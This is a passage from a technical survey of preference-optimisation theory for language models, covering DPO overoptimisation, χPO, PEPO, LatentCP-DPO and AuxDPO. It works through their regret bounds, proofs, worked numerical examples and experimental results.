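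DPO multiplies the odds of the bizarre answer by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.957 and lowers the expected true reward from 0.999 to 0.043. The failure occurs in one dataset in ten in this example, but a language model has an enormous number of rare responses, so a few of them will win by luck in almost any dataset.

The KL penalty does not prevent this because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The bizarre answer has become 957 times as likely, but the logarithm of 957 is 6.9. The total penalty is 0.64, less than the apparent gain in reward of 0.96. The coverage coefficient C^π averages the ratio itself and is about 915 for this policy. A penalty of β(C^π − 1)/2 would be 46, far more than any possible gain.

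Raising β to 0.5 would keep the bizarre answer below 1%, but it would also suppress real improvements. A true reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the better response over the other by only 1.22, compared with 2.7 at β = 0.1.

### What Huang and colleagues prove about DPO

Huang and colleagues turn this trade-off into a lower bound, using responses that never appear in the data. Their example has one prompt and a safe answer with reward 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. Two rare answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. All other responses have reward 0. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare answers.

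For large n, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare answer. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the example assumes the learner picks the wrong one. (Choosing at random would only halve the probability of failure.) No method can find the better rare answer from such data, but a good method should still do about as well as always giving the safe answer. The table shows this case for n = 1,000, with the gap measured against the safe answer.

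| β | DPO: probability of safe answer | DPO: gap | χPO: probability of safe answer | χPO: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.478 | 0.994 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.866 | 0.067 | 0.957 | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 0.940 | 0.030 | 0.865 | 0.068 |
| 0.20 | 0.914 | 0.043 | 0.791 | 0.105 |

DPO overoptimises when β is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here. At β = 0.15 and above, χPO has the larger gap because its penalty is stronger at the same β. But χPO can safely use a small β, and its smallest gap in the table is a tenth of DPO's.

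With this prompt alone, DPO could reach a gap of about 1/√n by setting β near 1/log n. The full construction therefore adds a second prompt, where the safe answer is better than the rest by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.05 at n = 1,000. DPO needs a small β to exploit such a small advantage, but a small β causes the failure on the first prompt. For every choice of β, the gap is at least log 2/(16 log n) with probability at least 6%. This lower bound is only 0.004 at n = 100,000, so the result is more informative about the rate than about the size of the loss. Squaring the number of comparisons only halves the bound, whereas χPO's gap on the same problem shrinks as 1/√n. Because the reference policy in the construction changes with n, the result describes a worst case at each sample size and does not show that DPO fails to converge on a fixed problem.

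The result also covers DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning term, a popular form of pessimism that takes little extra compute and raises the probability of responses from the reference policy. Earlier work proved single-policy guarantees for this method, but only for convex classes of reward functions, and neural networks do not form a convex class. In the construction, the extra term has the same value for both candidate policies, so it does not help to choose between them.

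### Why sampling from the policy helps

Song and colleagues attribute part of DPO's weakness to sampling. RLHF measures the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, whereas the DPO loss does not measure probability that has moved to responses outside the stored pairs. Earlier counterexamples assumed unbounded rewards or arbitrarily bad reward estimates, but Song and colleagues obtain theirs with bounded rewards.

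The global coverage condition for DPO requires one constant to bound π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every policy π in the class. A language model gives every token sequence some positive probability, so such a constant exists, but it is extremely large.

RLHF needs a limit on the ratio only for policies near the reference, but even this weaker condition can be hard to meet. If the KL divergence from the reference is at most k, the ratio for a response of probability p can still reach about e^(k/p). With k = 1 and p = 0.1, that is 22,000. Because limiting the KL divergence does not guarantee a small constant, Song and colleagues have to assume that the constant is reasonably small. They also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and uses fresh unlabelled samples to control the divergence. HyPO beat DPO on a summarisation task, but it requires generating responses during training.

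DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when the data contain only mediocre responses and the model generalises correctly to better ones. But in the one-prompt example of Huang and colleagues, when β is below the threshold, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset and shifts it to the worthless rare answer. A developer who sees both probabilities fall therefore cannot tell from that alone whether training is going well.

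### The χPO loss

Write u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the probability ratio. DPO's implicit reward is β log u. χPO replaces log u with φ(u) = u + log u, so the loss for a comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R_{\max}}\big[\beta\varphi(u_w)-\beta\varphi(u_l)\big]\Big),\qquad \varphi(u)=u+\log u,$$

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The clip cuts off reward differences outside the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. The new loss comes from adding a χ² penalty to the usual objective:

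$$J(\pi)-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(u-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,(C^\pi-1).$$

χPO uses this divergence because, by the last equality, it equals the coverage coefficient up to constants. The penalty therefore directly measures how far the policy has moved beyond the data.

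To find the optimal policy, fix a prompt. The combined penalty is β times the average of f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u under the reference policy. Raising the probability of a response y slightly adds r*(y) to the reward and βf′(u) to the penalty, per unit of probability. At the optimum, the net benefit must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability between two responses would improve the objective. Since f′(u) = u + log u, this gives

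$$r^\star(y)=\beta\,\varphi\big(u^\star(y)\big)+Z,$$

where Z depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, Z cancels when two rewards are subtracted, and putting a trainable policy in place of the optimum produces the χPO loss.

The KL term keeps every probability in the optimal policy positive, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero. With the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give a poor response a probability of exactly zero, and the equation for that response's reward then fails. Huang and colleagues show that a much smaller weight on the KL term barely changes the guarantee.

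The optimal χPO policy makes no response more than 1 + R_max/β times as likely as the reference policy does. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for DPO. In the earlier example with the lucky bizarre answer, χPO fits the same mistaken reward but gives that answer a probability of 0.009 instead of 0.957.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, with R_max at least 1. It adds two conditions on the policy class:

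- Policy realisability: Π contains the policy that maximises the objective with both penalties. This target differs from DPO's, so a class that is adequate for one method may be inadequate for the other.
- Bounded implicit rewards: for every policy in Π, the difference in βφ(u) between any two responses to the same prompt is at most V_max, where V_max ≥ R_max.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π̂ then satisfies, for every comparison policy π_c at once and up to constants,

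$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi_c}+\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

Choosing β to suit one comparison policy makes the last two terms of no larger order than the first. The gap here is in expected reward and excludes the penalty.

The guarantee does not depend on how well the data cover the other policies in the class. Some overoptimisation is therefore due to the algorithm, since data on which DPO fails may contain enough information for a better method.

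### The proof in four steps

Let r̂ = βφ(π̂/π_ref) be the implicit reward of the learned policy, and let Δ̂(a, b) and Δ*(a, b) be the differences in reward between responses a and b under r̂ and r*, respectively.

**Likelihood.** Minimising the χPO loss is maximum-likelihood estimation over at most |Π| candidate preference models, and realisability ensures that one of them is correct. A standard result bounds the average squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the fitted and true preference probabilities by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Converting probabilities back into rewards is costly where the logistic curve is flat, which introduces the exponential:

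$$\mathrm{err}^2:=\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R_{\max}}[\hat\Delta]-\Delta^\star\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{128\,R_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

**Change of measure.** This controls the error on pairs from the reference policy, but the proof needs it on responses from other policies. For any policy π, averaging over π is the same as averaging over π_ref with weights u. Leaving the clip aside, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

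$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big|\hat\Delta-\Delta^\star\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[u^2]}\;\mathrm{err}=\sqrt{C^\pi}\;\mathrm{err}.$$

Removing the clipping multiplies the right-hand side by at most 2V_max/R_max. The bound for any policy π is then κ√C^π, where κ = 2V_max·err/R_max is the resulting error.

**Cancellation.** The learned policy maximises the penalised objective when r̂ takes the place of the true reward. This follows from the derivation of the loss: r̂ was defined so that π̂ meets the optimality condition exactly, and the objective is concave. The comparison policy therefore scores no higher on it. Rearranging that inequality, and measuring all rewards relative to a response from π_ref, gives

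$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Big[\kappa\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}+\tfrac32\beta\,C^{\pi_c}\Big]+\Big[\kappa\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}-\tfrac12\beta\,C^{\hat\pi}\Big].$$

The left bracket contains the estimation error and the penalties for the comparison policy. This bracket uses KL ≤ 2D_χ². The paper's appendix uses KL ≤ D_χ², which is not always true, but this affects only the constants. The right bracket concerns the learned policy, whose coverage could be very poor. The error grows with √C and the penalty grows with C, so the penalty eventually outweighs the error, and the bracket never exceeds κ²/(2β). With DPO, the negative term would be a KL divergence, which can grow as slowly as log C, too slowly to cancel √C.

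The remaining bound is κ√C + (3/2)βC + κ²/(2β), where C is the value for the comparison policy. Setting β = κ/√C makes the bound 3κ√C. Substituting the value of κ gives about 68·V_max·exp(2R_max)·√(C log(|Π|/δ)/n), which proves the theorem with an explicit constant.

The assumption about V_max implies that no policy in the class raises any probability by more than a factor of about V_max/β. Using this bound alone, the error for the learned policy would be of order 1/√(βn), and balancing it against the penalty term βC would leave a gap of order n^(−1/3). The cancellation step improves this to n^(−1/2).

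The best β depends on C, which the developer does not know. Choosing β without C still gives a guarantee for every comparison policy, but with C in place of √C. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies come from a class of bounded reward functions, some β achieves the √C rate for all comparison policies at once, but they do not know how to find that β from data.

The χPO paper also analyses a two-stage version that fits an explicit reward model and then optimises it with a smoothed χ² penalty. Its bound does not contain V_max, because an explicit reward is easy to clip. Later work replaces χPO's logistic loss with a squared loss to handle labels that are both private and corrupted.

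### The bound in numbers

If R_max = V_max = 1, log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000, n = 100,000 and C = 4 (the coverage of a policy that always gives an answer the reference gives a quarter of the time), the square root is 0.2 and e² is 7.4. The bound is then 1.48, leaving out the constant 68 for now, which guarantees nothing because rewards only range from 0 to 1. The table shows how many comparisons the bound requires for a gap of 0.1.

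| Case | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Values above | 22 million |
| V_max = 2 | 87 million |
| β set without knowing C | 87 million |
| C = 100 | 546 million |
| R_max = V_max = 3 | 586 billion |
| Values above, with the constant 68 | 101 billion |

V_max = 2 is more realistic than V_max = 1, because Huang and colleagues obtain V_max = 2R_max for a class built from bounded reward functions.

An upper bound of 1.48 at n = 100,000 means only that the theorem cannot exclude a bad outcome at that sample size, not that χPO needs millions of comparisons to work. The proof allows for the worst class of a given size and for preferences in the flattest part of the logistic curve, and real problems may be far easier. The theorem cannot certify a particular trained model, but it is useful for comparing methods because it shows that χPO's penalty removes the dependence on the worst-covered policy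 in the class.

The paper's experiments used far less data. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the supervised dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors between 0.2 and 3.9 points.

| Method | β | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
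|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | 0.05 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 55.8 | 50.3 | 38.0 |
| χPO | 0.005 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | 0.005 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

With the standard β = 0.05 and one epoch, the methods are indistinguishable. χPO is much more robust to long training and a small β, as the theory suggests, but it also deteriorates after four epochs at β = 0.05. The comparison somewhat favours χPO, because Huang and colleagues tuned two extra parameters of its link function. They also changed that function to stabilise training. The theorem requires the summaries to come from the reference policy, which is impossible here because the dataset dates from 2020, before the Pythia models existed.

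### Pessimism from an ensemble

That mismatch is common, because developers often train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot see. χPO's penalty then measures distance from the wrong distribution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, from February 2026, introduces PEPO, an ensemble method, to deal with this.

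PEPO splits the comparisons into L equal parts and trains a separate policy on each with a modified DPO loss. To save memory, it stores each policy as a small set of weights added to a shared model. When generating, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it, after a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. If the bizarre answer wins one comparison by luck, only one policy trains on that comparison, and the lower probabilities from the other policies determine the minimum.

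The modified loss makes the estimates within each member more conservative by shifting the logistic curve. In the version the theorem covers, the shift lowers a response's estimated win rate to what it would be if the response had lost two more comparisons, so one win in one comparison counts as one in three.

The proof has the same structure as χPO's. With enough members, the ensemble's estimate of each response's advantage over a typical response in the data is, with high probability, no higher than the true advantage. The learned policy therefore cannot profit from overestimated rewards, and only the error for the comparison policy remains. For finite sets of X prompts and A responses, the regularised gap is at most, up to logarithmic factors and powers of R_max,

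$$\min\left\{\sqrt{C^\star E},\;\frac{C^\star_\infty E}{\beta}\right\},\qquad E=\frac{e^{R_{\max}}XA^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

C* is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, computed with the unknown data distribution in place of π_ref. C*_∞ is the largest probability ratio for that policy and is never smaller than C*.

The square-root rate holds at any β. Its proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to an error that enters linearly, as in χPO. The faster rate comes from the squared-error argument for log-linear policies, in which the loss is proportional to the squared reward error divided by β. This argument needs the stricter coefficient because it averages squared errors over the comparison policy's responses. At a fixed β, ten times as much data reduces the faster bound by a factor of 10 and the square-root bound by a factor of 3.2. If both coefficients are 4 and β = 0.1, the faster bound is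 smaller when E is below 0.0025. At E = 0.0001, the faster bound is 0.004 and the square-root bound is 0.02. The faster rate applies only to the regularised gap.

PEPO's bound keeps C* under the square root even when C* is unknown, whereas χPO's bound then has C* outside the root. The sample size PEPO needs also grows only as e^(R_max), compared with e^(4R_max) for χPO, which suggests that much of the exponential factor in χPO's bound is an artifact of the proof.

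The main weakness is that the guarantee applies only to finite sets of prompts and responses, with no generalisation between them. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible responses each, R_max = 1, C* = 4 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take more than 30 billion comparisons, even without the omitted factors. The theorem also requires L to be at least 3.5·log(XA²/δ), which is 67 members here. No method yet combines a general policy class, an unknown data distribution and a single-policy guarantee.

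The experiments used two or three members. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models including GPT-4, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose in the first few epochs and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and levelled off. Taking the best epoch for each method, the win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were:

| Model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with supervised term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
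| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

The theorem does not cover the version of PEPO that produced these figures, because the main experiments applied the minimum token by token for speed. Exact sampling proposes whole responses and rejects many of them, which takes longer the more the ensemble members disagree. It gave the best win rate in a separate test. PEPO also produces an ensemble instead of a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

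### Pessimism from conformal prediction

*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the labels using conformal prediction, a method for building sets of outcomes that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability.

The developer first trains an ordinary DPO policy, the pilot, on part of the labelled data. The developer then scores each comparison in a separate calibration set by the negative log-probability that the pilot gives to the recorded choice. For a permitted miss rate γ and n_cal calibration comparisons, the threshold is the ⌈(n_cal + 1)(1 − γ)⌉-th lowest score. With 999 comparisons and γ = 0.2, it is the 800th lowest. The conformal prediction set for a new pair contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold.

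Suppose the threshold corresponds to a pilot probability of 0.35. If the pilot splits a pair 90 to 10, the set contains one outcome, and if it splits the pair 60 to 40, the set contains both. The set contains the true choice with probability at least 1 − γ on average over pairs. This guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration pairs and the new pair carries no information, so it holds even if the pilot is inaccurate.

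The method converts these prediction sets for observed choices into sets of plausible reward differences. It keeps every difference under which the Bradley–Terry model gives the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is a larger permitted miss rate. If the true difference is excluded, the actual choice falls outside the prediction set with probability above γ/α. Choices fall outside their prediction sets at most a fraction γ of the time overall, so the true difference can be excluded for at most a fraction α of pairs.

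Training then uses additional unlabelled pairs and maximises the log-likelihood under the least favourable plausible reward difference for each pair. With γ = 0.06 and α = 0.3, γ/α is 0.2. The training objective for a pair is highest when the policy's implied preference for response A is 80% if the prediction set contains only A, or 50% if it contains both responses.

These targets create a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose that people actually prefer A 95% of the time, a reward difference of 2.9. An 80% target corresponds to a difference of only 1.4, however many unlabelled pairs the developer adds. The upper bound on the regularised gap reflects this:

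$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_{\mathrm{comp}}}{\beta}\left[\mathcal{E}_\Pi+\Psi+\frac{d_\Pi+\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\mathrm{opt}}}\right].$$

Here n_opt is the number of unlabelled pairs and d_Π measures the complexity of the policy class. Only the last term shrinks as n_opt grows. 𝓔_Π is the approximation error when the policy class cannot represent π*. Ψ is the error added by the conformal sets, and it increases with γ, with γ/α and with the share of pairs whose set does not contain exactly one outcome. More calibration data reduces only one part of Ψ. Lowering γ can raise the total, because it makes the threshold more permissive and more of the sets then contain both outcomes.

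A matching lower bound shows that the bias is real. For some problems that satisfy the assumptions, and for γ below α/2, the regularised gap is at least a constant times

$$\frac{d_\Pi}{n_{\mathrm{opt}}}+\Big(1-\frac{2\gamma}{\alpha}\Big)^2\Big(\gamma+\frac1{n_{\mathrm{cal}}}\Big)$$

with probability at least 1/16, given a pilot sample of a kind that can occur. With γ = 0.06 and α = 0.3, the part that remains with unlimited unlabelled and calibration data is 0.022 times the constant.

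The guarantee is also weaker than χPO's on coverage. The coefficient C_comp takes a worst case over every policy in the class, averaging over responses from each, so it is not a single-policy coefficient. LatentCP-DPO treats pairs cautiously when the preferred response is unclear, but its objective does not penalise responses that appear in no pair.

In synthetic tests with known rewards, the gap fell as unlabelled pairs accumulated and then levelled off above zero, consistent with the lower bound. The main language-model experiment trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 on rankings of six responses. It measured how many of the 720 possible rankings a conformal set had to include to reach a given coverage, with smaller sets being more informative. Over three runs, the sets were 2.8% smaller on average than with DPO, and accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, against 66.5% for DPO. These measurements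 test how well a policy ranks existing responses, not the quality of what it writes. The experiment also used γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, which are outside the range of the lower bound. At those values, (γ/α)² alone adds 0.44 to Ψ, so the upper bound gives little information about the trained models.

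## When the policy class cannot express the true reward

Collecting more comparisons reduces the statistical errors in the earlier bounds but does not help when the policy class is too small to contain the target. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO can then return a policy with a lower expected reward than the reference policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare this failure with the corresponding one in RLHF, where the reward class may be too small. Both papers still assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

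### DPO as a weighted projection

DPO's derivation assumes an unrestricted policy class. A model with d weights can express only a d-dimensional family of implicit rewards, but the true reward assigns a separate number to each prompt-response pair, and there are far more pairs than weights.

Let 𝓡 be the set of implicit rewards that policies in the class can produce. Suppose that the dataset contains n(x, a, b) comparisons of responses a and b to prompt x, and write p_r(x, a, b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) for the preference probability under a reward r. Gopalan and colleagues show that the policy minimising the expected DPO loss has the implicit reward

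$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{x,a,b}n(x,a,b)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^\star}(x,a,b)\,\Vert\,p_r(x,a,b)\big),$$

where each KL divergence compares two biased coins. The proof is short. The expected loss on a pair equals this divergence plus the entropy of the true preference, and the entropy does not depend on the policy.

DPO therefore projects the true reward onto 𝓡, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If 𝓡 contains the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the frequencies do not matter. Otherwise, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, and the frequencies determine which pairs DPO fits better. The criterion measures only how well the implicit reward predicts choices, so a good fit can still produce a bad policy.

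### Three responses and one parameter

The example that Gopalan and colleagues use has one prompt and three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1)}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0) and has an expected reward of 1. Up to a constant, the implicit reward is (c, −c, 0) with c = βθ. Response 2 is the best, so θ should be negative. No value of c reproduces the true rewards, because in this class the third implicit reward is always halfway between the other two.

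Write n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ for the numbers of comparisons of each pair. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2c)-\sigma(-1)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(c)-\sigma(1)\big]+n_{23}\big[\sigma(c)-\sigma(-2)\big]=0.$$

If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the middle term dominates and c is close to 1. The implicit reward is then about (1, −1, 0). It predicts the common comparison correctly, but the class forces response 2's implicit reward to be the negative of response 1's, so raising response 1 lowers response 2, the best response. At β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the expected reward is 2.915/3.010 ≈ 0.968.

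The table repeats the calculation for other datasets and compares DPO with exact RLHF, which maximises the true regularised objective over the same policies.

| Method and data | c | Expected reward, β = 10 | Expected reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, only pair 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.968 | 0.845 |
| DPO, n₁₂ = n₂₃ = 5, n₁₃ = 50 | 0.40 | 0.987 | 0.896 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 1.014 | 1.167 |
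| Exact RLHF | −0.53 (β = 10), −1.00 (β = 1) | 1.018 | 1.418 |

The two middle rows match the published figures at β = 1 to within rounding. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, DPO gives the best response a probability of 0.21, the lowest of the three. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal occurs when pair 1–3 makes up more than about 65% of the data.

More data in the same proportions cannot fix this. Multiplying all three counts by 100 multiplies the equation by 100, so c does not change. With 60 comparisons, the standard error of c is about 0.22, so DPO occasionally gets the right sign by chance. With 6,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and DPO returns the wrong order almost every time.

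Lowering β does not help either, contrary to the claim that a small β removes the misspecification error. If only pair 1–3 appears in the data, c stays at 1 and θ = 1/β grows as β falls. At β = 0.1, DPO almost always gives response 1, while exact RLHF almost always gives response 2.

The global coverage condition of Song and colleagues holds here, because no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the uniform reference does. Global coverage therefore does not guarantee that DPO succeeds when the policy class is too small.

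The result depends more on the pair frequencies. If both responses in each pair came from the uniform reference policy, as most of the theorems assume, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve on the reference. The reversal occurs only if the dataset is built some other way, as is common in practice.

Even when responses are sampled from the reference, DPO can lower the expected reward. In one example, three responses have rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the policy is proportional to (e^{0.35θ}, e^θ, 1), the reference is uniform and each pair is compared equally often. At β = 1, DPO sets θ to about 0.21 and the expected reward falls from 3.67 to 3.62. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward differences, so the fit gives too little weight to how much better the first response is.

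### Close to the reference policy

Gopalan and colleagues explain the failure by studying policies near the reference, which is where training ends up when β is large. Let s(y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y) at the reference parameters θ₀. For a small change in the parameters, the implicit reward is approximately

$$\hat r_\theta(y)\approx\beta\,s(y)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The set 𝓡 is then approximately a flat subspace. In the same approximation, the expected reward is linear in θ − θ₀ and the KL penalty is quadratic, so exact RLHF has the solution

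$$\theta^\star=\theta_0+\frac1\beta F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[s(y)\,r^\star(y)\big],\qquad F=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[s(y)s(y)^\top\big],$$

where F† is the pseudoinverse of F. This is a natural gradient step, which means a gradient step that measures distance by the change in the policy instead of the change in the weights. In the three-response example, the expectation is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* = −0.5/β.

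The rewards enter this formula only through the average of s(y)r*(y), so adding to r* any vector δ for which the average of s(y)δ(y) is zero leaves the RLHF policy unchanged. These vectors form a null space, which in the example consists of the vectors with equal first and second entries. To first order, changing θ moves probability between responses 1 and 2 without changing the probability of response 3, so the reward of response 3 does not affect the RLHF policy. But DPO also uses comparisons with response 3 to set θ, and if these comparisons are common enough, they determine the sign of θ.

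The identity for the regularised gap, β·KL(π‖π*), connects the two methods. For large β, it gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\pi_\theta)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r^\star-\hat r_\theta\big),$$

with π* again the best unrestricted policy. With only pair 1–3 in the data, r* − r̂ is (0, 3, 0), its variance is 2, and the approximate gap at β = 10 is 0.100. The exact gap is 0.098.

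RLHF minimises this variance over the class. DPO does approximately the same if the pairs come from π_ref and the reward differences are small, because its loss is then close to a squared error. In the example, a squared error with equal counts gives c = −0.5, the local RLHF solution. DPO gives −0.43 instead because the logistic curve flattens. Near the reference, then, DPO does worse than RLHF in the same class either because the pair frequencies do not match π_ref or because the reward differences are large.

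Given the true reward and exact optimisation, RLHF also guarantees an expected reward no lower than the reference policy's, which DPO does not. The reference policy belongs to the class and its KL penalty is zero, so the best policy in the class scores at least J(π_ref) on the regularised objective. The penalty is never negative, so that policy's expected reward is also at least J(π_ref). If the fitted reward differences are wrong by at most e, the expected reward can fall below the reference by at most e. If RLHF were restricted to rewards of the form (c, −c, 0), it would fit the same c as DPO and return the same bad policy.

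### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that gives DPO extra variables to represent the part of the reward that does not affect the RLHF policy. It adds an offset δ to each response's implicit reward and trains θ and the offsets together. The offsets must lie in the null space. Locally, the null space and the implicit rewards together span every possible reward, so the combined model can fit the preferences exactly.

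In the example, the combined reward is (c + a, −c + a, b). The first two entries differ by 2c, and the true difference is −1, so c = −0.5 regardless of the pair frequencies. At β = 1, the expected reward is 1.199. Two established variants of DPO are IPO, which uses a squared loss, and DPOP, which penalises lowering the probability of preferred responses. Under the skewed counts, both also fell below the reference, with rewards of 0.969.

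AuxDPO still needs enough comparisons to connect all three responses. If only pair 1–3 appears, many combinations of c, a and b fit perfectly, so θ is undetermined. Removing the bias can also increase the variance. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, the estimated reward difference between responses 1 and 2 has a standard error of 0.82, by a rough large-sample calculation. The true difference is 1, so AuxDPO would get the sign wrong about one time in nine.

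For a real dataset with n pairs, AuxDPO uses 2n offsets and replaces the exact constraint with a penalty:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_i^w)-\hat r_\theta(y_i^l)+\delta_i^w-\delta_i^l\big)+\lambda\left\Vert\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\delta_i^w s_i^w+\delta_i^l s_i^l\big)\right\Vert^2.$$

This version has a weakness in large models, where, as Gopalan and colleagues note, n is typically much smaller than the number of weights. The 2n gradient vectors are then usually linearly independent, so only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The implementation avoids this by enforcing the constraint loosely within each batch and adding a small term that favours larger offsets. The theory therefore does not fully explain why AuxDPO works on a network with billions of weights.

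The local analysis also covers a narrower range of β than the method is used with. The supporting theorem states that, for any chosen tolerance, the distance between the AuxDPO and RLHF solutions is at most a constant multiple of that tolerance once β is large enough. But both solutions approach θ₀ at a rate of 1/β, so the reference policy would also meet this bound for large enough β. Comparing βθ is more informative. In the example, AuxDPO gives −0.50 at every β, while exact RLHF gives −0.53 at β = 10 and −1.00 at β = 1. AuxDPO moves in the right direction, but at β = 1 its step is half as long as it should be. Rafailov and colleagues' default is β = 0.1, where the approximation has no guarantee.

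Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models, using the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) and RewardBench 2 (preference judgements). In one setting, they trained and tested on separate parts of the same benchmark. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmark. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the initial model, where accuracy means scoring the preferred or correct response higher than the other.

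| Model and benchmark | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
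| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. When the eight-billion-parameter Llama generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO on UltraFeedback and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

These tests show that AuxDPO can help, but they do not show that misspecification is the reason. They measure accuracy, not expected reward, and the largest gains came after training on a different dataset from the test. A better test varies how much of the network is trainable. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO had a larger advantage when they trained only the last block or a small adapter, which fits the theory. AuxDPO also needs more memory. It reserved about 81 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

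### When the reward class is too small as well

The comparison above assumes that RLHF has the true reward. In practice, RLHF has to learn the reward, and its reward class may also be too small. Shi and colleagues therefore compare RLHF and DPO for each combination of adequate and inadequate reward and policy classes, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge both methods by the regularised objective.

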